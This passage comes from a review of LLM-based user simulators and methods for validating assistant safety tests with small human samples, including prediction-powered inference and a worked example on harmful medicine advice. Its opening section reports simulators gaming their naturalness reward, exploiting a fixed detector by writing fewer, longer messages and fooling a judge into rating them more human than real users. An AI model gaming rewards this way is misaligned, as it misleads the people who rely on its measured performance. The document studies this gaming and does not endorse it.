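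Training a simulator to sound natural can go badly. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on real users' messages and rewarded it for conveying its whole task and for sounding natural. In early trials, they scored naturalness with a fixed detector of simulated messages. Within 75 training steps, the model was getting the maximum reward, mainly by writing fewer, much longer messages.

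The researchers then checked several versions with three other detectors, counting a conversation as natural if it fooled at least one.

| What decided the reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| No such reward | 42.0% |
| A fixed detector | 11.3% |
| A judge model giving a score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| A judge model comparing simulated and real conversations | 24.5% |
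| A detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Rewarding the model for satisfying a judge made it less natural than training it without that reward. Retraining the detector worked better because the detector kept learning to recognize the model's latest ways of evading detection. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites a similar result, in which training against a judge made a model assign lower probability to what people actually wrote.

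In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulated user when a judge could not distinguish its message from the real person's. In early runs, the judge began to rate the simulated messages as more human than the real ones, so the researchers capped the reward. As a further precaution, they used a different judge for the final test, which showed a large improvement on chats.

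A test with 360 people gave weaker support for the new training. Participants saw a real message and a simulated one, and chose the one they thought the real user had written. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the simulated message about 50% of the time. On chats, a simulator trained only to imitate real messages was already close to that, at 49%, and the new training raised the figure to 57%. On Reddit, the new training raised it from 41% to 50%.

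However, the participants were usually no better than the judge, and often worse, at identifying the real message, so their failure to spot a simulated message is not strong evidence that it was realistic. The 57% figure is also a warning sign by the researchers' own reasoning, because a simulated user should not seem more human than real people do.

Other human checks were more favourable. Mehri and colleagues took 100 pairs of simulated conversations, excluding pairs their judge had scored equally, and picked the one they preferred in each pair without seeing the scores. They agreed with the judge on 88 pairs, but on only 80.5% of those scored one point apart. For HumanLM, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and compared their replies with three simulated ones. They rated HumanLM's reply the closest 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two.

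### Which gaps have narrowed

UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues trained with the regularly updated detector, is the strongest recent evidence of progress. They call a simulated conversation valid if it conveys at least 80% of the task, ends with a stop signal, avoids basic faults such as word-for-word repetition, and passes as human on at least one of the three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 13.0% for UserLM-8B and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations met the same criteria 80.2% of the time.

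UserLM-2.0 also reveals its task at a more human pace. Real users conveyed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while two general-purpose models conveyed between 70% and 77%. About a third of UserLM-2.0's messages only repeated earlier information, almost exactly the human rate. But it used 59 words per piece of information, compared with 34 for people.

The gap is much larger for complicated tasks. When the user had seven pieces of information to convey, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real. For the same model before reward training, a detector trained to recognise that version gave an average of 25.3%. The reward training therefore made the model better at its task but easier for a specialised detector to recognise.

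Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers' own tests, which use software to assess whether simulated users seem human. Balog and Bakken's comparison with real pupils is an exception, and it shows that knowledge is still hard to simulate even when the average score is right. Simulated reactions to an assistant's mistakes are also still weak, since the one prompt designed to improve them made them worse.

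Gul and colleagues did not test whether assistants get the same scores or rankings with UserLM-2.0 as with people. They trained and tested it with a single assistant, on chats without tools. They also trained it on WildChat, where Zhu and colleagues found few profiles of people over 55, so a tester has little reason to assume it would play Ruth well.

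## What validation study would be enough?

A validation study should test the exact result that a decision depends on, because general agreement between a simulation and people can be misleading. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. When researchers analysed these labels as if they were human ones, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the model's errors weren't random. More simulated data would have made the intervals narrower without making them more accurate.

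Suppose a company wants to know how often its assistant gives harmful advice to people like Ruth. It can afford 10,000 simulated conversations but only 500 with real people. The best use of the human conversations is to measure the simulation's error and subtract it from the simulated rate.

### Fixing the claim

The company first writes down what it wants to measure, which is the share of conversations in which the assistant approves a dangerous combination of medicines. It limits the claim to UK adults who ask about taking a painkiller with a prescription drug, and to what the assistant replies. Finding out whether patients follow the advice would take a different study.

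The company also decides that it needs to know the rate to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence. Before collecting any data, it records the model and prompt for the simulated user, the judge's instructions, and the groups of users it will examine separately. If it left these choices until later, it could pick whichever combination made the assistant look safest.

### Choosing scenarios and people

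The company needs a defined set of scenarios to sample from. It could build this set from anonymised questions in its own logs, recording for each one the medicines, the person's age and how much they revealed at first. It then draws 10,500 scenarios at random. The simulated user plays all of them, and people also play a random 500, which become the pairs.

Random selection matters more here than a large sample. If the company gave people only the easy scenarios, it would learn the simulation's error only on those. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that defined every possible scenario in advance and sampled from the list. Its estimate of the model's accuracy was valid even if the model had memorised some of them, because the estimate applied only to that list.

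Each participant has one conversation, because several from the same person would not be independent. Participants receive the facts of the scenario but no suggested wording, and a pharmacist corrects any bad advice afterwards. If someone gives up halfway, the company keeps the conversation, because dropping it could bias the results. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when results are missing for reasons connected to the results themselves, every method it examined is biased, including using human data alone.

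The company should also have two people each play some of the same scenarios, as Zhou and colleagues did when three groups covered the same tasks. If two people given the same facts often get different results, no simulated user can closely predict either person's result.

Pharmacists score the human conversations without help from a model, because *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that judge models make systematic errors. If 3.4% of conversations are harmful, a judge that misses a tenth of those and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones would report a rate of 5.0%. A judge model can still score the simulated conversations if it scores all 10,500 the same way, because the correction then covers the judge's errors as well as the simulated user's.

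### How a small human sample corrects a large simulated one

The correction is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many easily produced predictions and a few hard-to-get measurements. Mozer points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) that, for averages, it is the same formula survey statisticians have used since the 1970s.

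The estimate has two parts:

estimate = simulated rate in the large sample + average of (human result − simulated result) in the pairs

Each result is 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If 2.0% of conversations in the large simulated sample are harmful, and the rate in the pairs is 1.4 percentage points higher for real people than for simulated users, the estimated rate for real people is 3.4%. This works even if the simulated user is inaccurate, though a poor one makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

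The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the company repeated the study:

standard error = √(*s*²_diff / *n* + *s*²_sim / *N*)

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *N* is the number of other simulated conversations, *s*²_diff is the variance of the human-minus-simulated differences, and *s*²_sim is the variance of the simulated results. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

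The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The pairs and the large sample come from the same population of scenarios.
- Nobody has used the 500 human conversations to train the simulated user or choose its prompt. Song and colleagues show with housing data that reusing data in this way makes the intervals too narrow.
- The conversations are independent of one another.
- The pairs are separate from the large sample. If they were part of it, the formula would need another term, which would be small here.
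- The sample contains enough failures for the usual bell-curve approximation to hold.

### Two possible results

In both invented cases, 17 of the 500 conversations with people are harmful. The simulated users differ in whether they expose the same failures as the people do.

| | Weak simulated user | Strong simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fail with people | 17 | 17 |
| Pairs that fail with the simulated user | 10 | 15 |
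| Pairs that fail with both | 5 | 14 |
| Pairs where the results differ | 17 | 4 |
| Simulated rate in the other 10,000 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Correction | +1.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Estimate | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Standard error | 0.83 points | 0.43 points |
| Human conversations that would be as precise | 472 | 1,740 |

With the strong simulated user, four of the 500 pairs differ. The variance of the differences is 4/500 − 0.004², or about 0.0080. The variance of the simulated results is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291. The standard error is √(0.0080/500 + 0.0291/10,000), or 0.43 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 4.3%, which meets the company's tolerance.

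The 500 human conversations alone would have given the same estimate with a standard error of 0.81 points. Adding 10,000 conversations with the weak simulated user raises the standard error to 0.83. Song and colleagues explain that when the simulated sample is much larger than the human one, the correction helps only if the variance of the simulated results is less than twice their covariance with the human results. For the weak simulated user, the variance is 0.0196, just above twice the covariance, which is 0.0186.

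A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the simulation less weight when it predicts people poorly:

estimate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate in the large sample − simulated rate in the pairs)

The analyst chooses λ to minimize the variance. For the weak simulated user, λ is about 0.45 and the standard error falls to 0.76 points, the same as about 570 human conversations alone would give.

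A common significance test would have missed how bad the weak simulated user is. Its rate was 1.4 points too low, but the 95% interval for this error runs from −0.2 to 3.0 points. Because the interval includes zero, a tester could report no significant difference from people, even though the simulated user exposed only five of the 17 failures. The tester should instead check whether the interval rules out errors too large to accept.

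The result for the strong simulated user is also less certain than it looks, because only four pairs differed. Another sample could easily contain ten differing pairs, which would raise the standard error to about 0.65 points and put the result outside the company's tolerance.

### How much help to expect

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up toy kitchen items, then repeated the trials in a physics simulation. Using 60 pairs of real and simulated trials plus several hundred extra simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for one control program, where real and simulated scores had an average correlation of 0.72, and by over 20% for another, where the correlation was 0.59. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulation did not reduce the number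 of real trials needed.

Running more simulations helped only up to a point, because the differences between the paired results limited the gain. The same is true of the strong simulated user, whose standard error would fall only from 0.43 to 0.40 points even with unlimited simulated conversations.

The robotics team improved its pairs by simulating each real trial many times, with the object in slightly different positions, and averaging the scores. A safety tester could likewise run each scenario 20 times with the simulated user and use the share of conversations that were harmful. This would reduce chance variation without requiring more people, though the tester would also have to run each scenario in the large sample 20 times.

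Adding simulated people to real data has so far helped less than adding simulated kitchen items. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In another study, of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

The weak simulated user's correlation with people is 0.37, compared with 0.87 for the strong one. The weak one is probably closer to what a company would get today, since its correlation is close to SimulatorArena's figures for single conversations. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human results needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation, so a company using the weak simulated user would need about 13% fewer human results.

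Researchers are still developing ways to get more from the same data. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) extends the method to cases where the model's errors don't follow a straight line, and reports improvements over earlier methods on four datasets.

### Checking effects and subgroups

If the company also wants to know whether a new version of the assistant is safer, it needs human conversations with both versions. It could recruit another 500 people and randomly assign all 1,000 participants to the old version or the new one.

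The study must then correct the simulated failure rate of each version separately. Suppose both versions fail 4% of the time with real users, but the simulated rates are 3% for the old version and 1% for the new one. The average error is 2 points, so applying that correction to both would give 5% and 3%, and the new version would look safer when it isn't. Separate corrections of 1 and 3 points would give the correct 4% for both. Mozer shows that collecting more human data does not reduce the bias caused by using a single correction.

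The company can test its method by comparing the old version of the assistant with itself, as in the negative controls for user drift. If it finds a clear difference, the sampling or the correction is flawed.

Subgroups also need their own corrections, but a sample of 500 leaves few people in each. If 100 of the participants are over 65, probably only three or four of their conversations will be harmful. With human data alone, the 95% interval for that group's rate of harmful conversations would be about ±3.6 percentage points. The company should choose the few groups that matter most, recruit more people from them, and weight the results so that the overall rate still represents all users. Mozer recommends collecting more human data where the simulation's errors vary most, a rule that survey statisticians have followed since 1934.

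### Changing the simulated user

The company will also want to use its simulated user for everyday development without collecting new human conversations each time, so it needs to know how much the results depend on the model and prompt. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several models playing the user.

Ye and colleagues propose a more complete robustness audit. The researcher states the claim, lists the design choices that might affect it, and decides in advance which results would still support it. The researcher then varies those choices, reports what changed, and limits the claim accordingly.

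The audit separates changes that should affect the result from those that shouldn't. If the failure rate rises when the simulated patients are older, the company may have learned something about older patients, and it should limit its claim to the ages it tested. Ye and colleagues call this kind of result "scope-limited". If the rate rises because someone rewrote the persona as a bulleted list, they call the result "implementation-sensitive", because it depends on how the company built the test. A claim can also be "robust" or "inconclusive".

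Nobody can vary every choice in a study, so Ye and colleagues suggest starting with those most closely connected to the claim, trying several alternatives for each, and using models from different developers. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, changing the persona's format had about the same effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2, about half that effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost none on DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format was unimportant. Changing how the game's history was presented to the models had little effect.

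A test can provide enough evidence for one claim but not for another. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), which tests assistants that use tools, reports that its conclusions held across changes to the models running the test. Extra training improved the assistant in all three set-ups. But with the same judge, the untrained assistant scored 53.75 when GPT-5 ran the simulation and 64.59 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The test therefore supports the claim that training helped, but a company that needed the assistant's actual success rate would have two estimates almost 11 points apart.

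*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) also separates the direction of an effect from its size. It reran selected findings with users simulated by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several effects had the same direction with all three, but the results of a task about stopping for breakfast depended on which model played the user. Other parts of the set-up sometimes changed too, so the simulated user may not have caused all the differences.

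In the medicine study, the company can repeat the calculation with each alternative simulated user and the same 500 human conversations. The corrected rates should be close, even if the uncorrected ones differ widely. If they aren't, the company should check whether the pairs were a random sample and whether a model changed partway through.

### Why rare harms need so many people

Some harms are too rare for 500 human conversations to reveal. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

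(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 500 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one in 167. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 human conversations without a failure. If one conversation failed, the company would need about 47,000 in total.

Even a safe assistant would often fail this test. If its true failure rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 conversations without a failure.

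Prediction-powered inference does not remove this limit, and its usual formula can hide it. Suppose there are no failures in any of the 500 pairs, and one failure in the 10,000 other simulated conversations. The human and simulated results match in every pair, so the formula makes no correction for errors in the simulation and estimates a failure rate of 0.01%, plus or minus 0.02 percentage points. But the human conversations don't rule out a rate of 0.6%, 20 times the top of that range, because people may cause failures that the simulated user never does. Badithela and colleagues use an interval that remains valid for small samples, but it would be very wide with so few human results.

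For rare harms, a company can use simulated users to look for failures, then count how often those failures happen during a limited release. The release could quickly supply 30,000 real conversations. But if one in 10,000 conversations includes a harmful reply, about three people would receive one, so the company would need to be able to catch and correct the mistakes.

### Reporting the result and deciding when it expires

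With the strong simulated user, the company could report that the assistant approved a dangerous combination in an estimated 3.4% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 4.3%. It should name the versions of the assistant, simulated user and judge, and say that the participants were UK adults acting out scenarios. It should also state that the result doesn't cover children, other languages or other medical questions.

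The result applies only while those conditions hold. The company should decide in advance which changes would invalidate the result and which parts of the study it would then have to repeat.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New assistant, including new instructions or tools | People and the simulated user may react differently to it | Human and simulated conversations |
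| New model or prompt for the simulated user | Its errors may be different | Simulated conversations only |
| New judge model | It may make different mistakes | The judge's scoring only |
| New user group or subject | The pairs no longer represent the people or questions involved | New scenarios, with human and simulated conversations |

The company can check a new simulated user without collecting more human conversations, because the existing 500 remain valid unless developers have used them to build it. Mozer warns that companies often update their models without notice. If a model is updated after the simulated user has played the pairs but before it finishes the large sample, the correction will no longer fit. The company should use a fixed version of the model where it can, and run the pairs and the large sample at the same time.

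A new assistant is a bigger problem, because companies mainly use simulated users to avoid repeating human tests with every version. For a small update, a company might repeat only 100 pairs. With the strong simulated user, it could then detect only changes in error of about 2 points or more. That may be enough to catch a serious problem, but not to renew a claim meant to be accurate to within one point.

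### Is it worth the cost?

The most common objection to this kind of checking is that it is too expensive. In *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say that simulations of public policy are hard to validate partly because large real-world studies are expensive and difficult. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small laboratory could not audit every design choice, but reply that exploratory work needs only light checks and that researchers can say which choices they left untested.

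Hullman and colleagues object that once researchers have enough human data to measure the simulation's error, they may have enough to answer the question without the simulation. In the medicine study, whether this is true depends on how good the simulated user is. Dou and colleagues estimate that a simulated conversation costs at most 3% as much as a human one. At 3%, the company's 10,500 simulated conversations would cost as much as 315 human ones, and the whole study as much as 815. With the strong simulated user, the study would be as precise as one with 1,740 human conversations. With the weak one, its standard error would be 0.83 points, and the company would do better to drop the simulation and talk to 815 people, which would reduce the error to 0.63.

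The company can find out which case it is in by running the 500 pairs first. It can then pay for the other 10,000 conversations only if the results agree closely enough by a rule it set beforehand.

Another objection, from *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, is that current methods cannot guarantee precise predictions about people, because language models are sensitive to their prompts and behave inconsistently. The paper accepts simulations for exploring ideas if the patterns remain stable across repeated runs, rewordings and different models. This is a strong argument against publishing an uncorrected failure rate, but a weaker one if human conversations are used to correct the rate, because those conversations then determine whether the estimate is right and the simulation affects only its precision.
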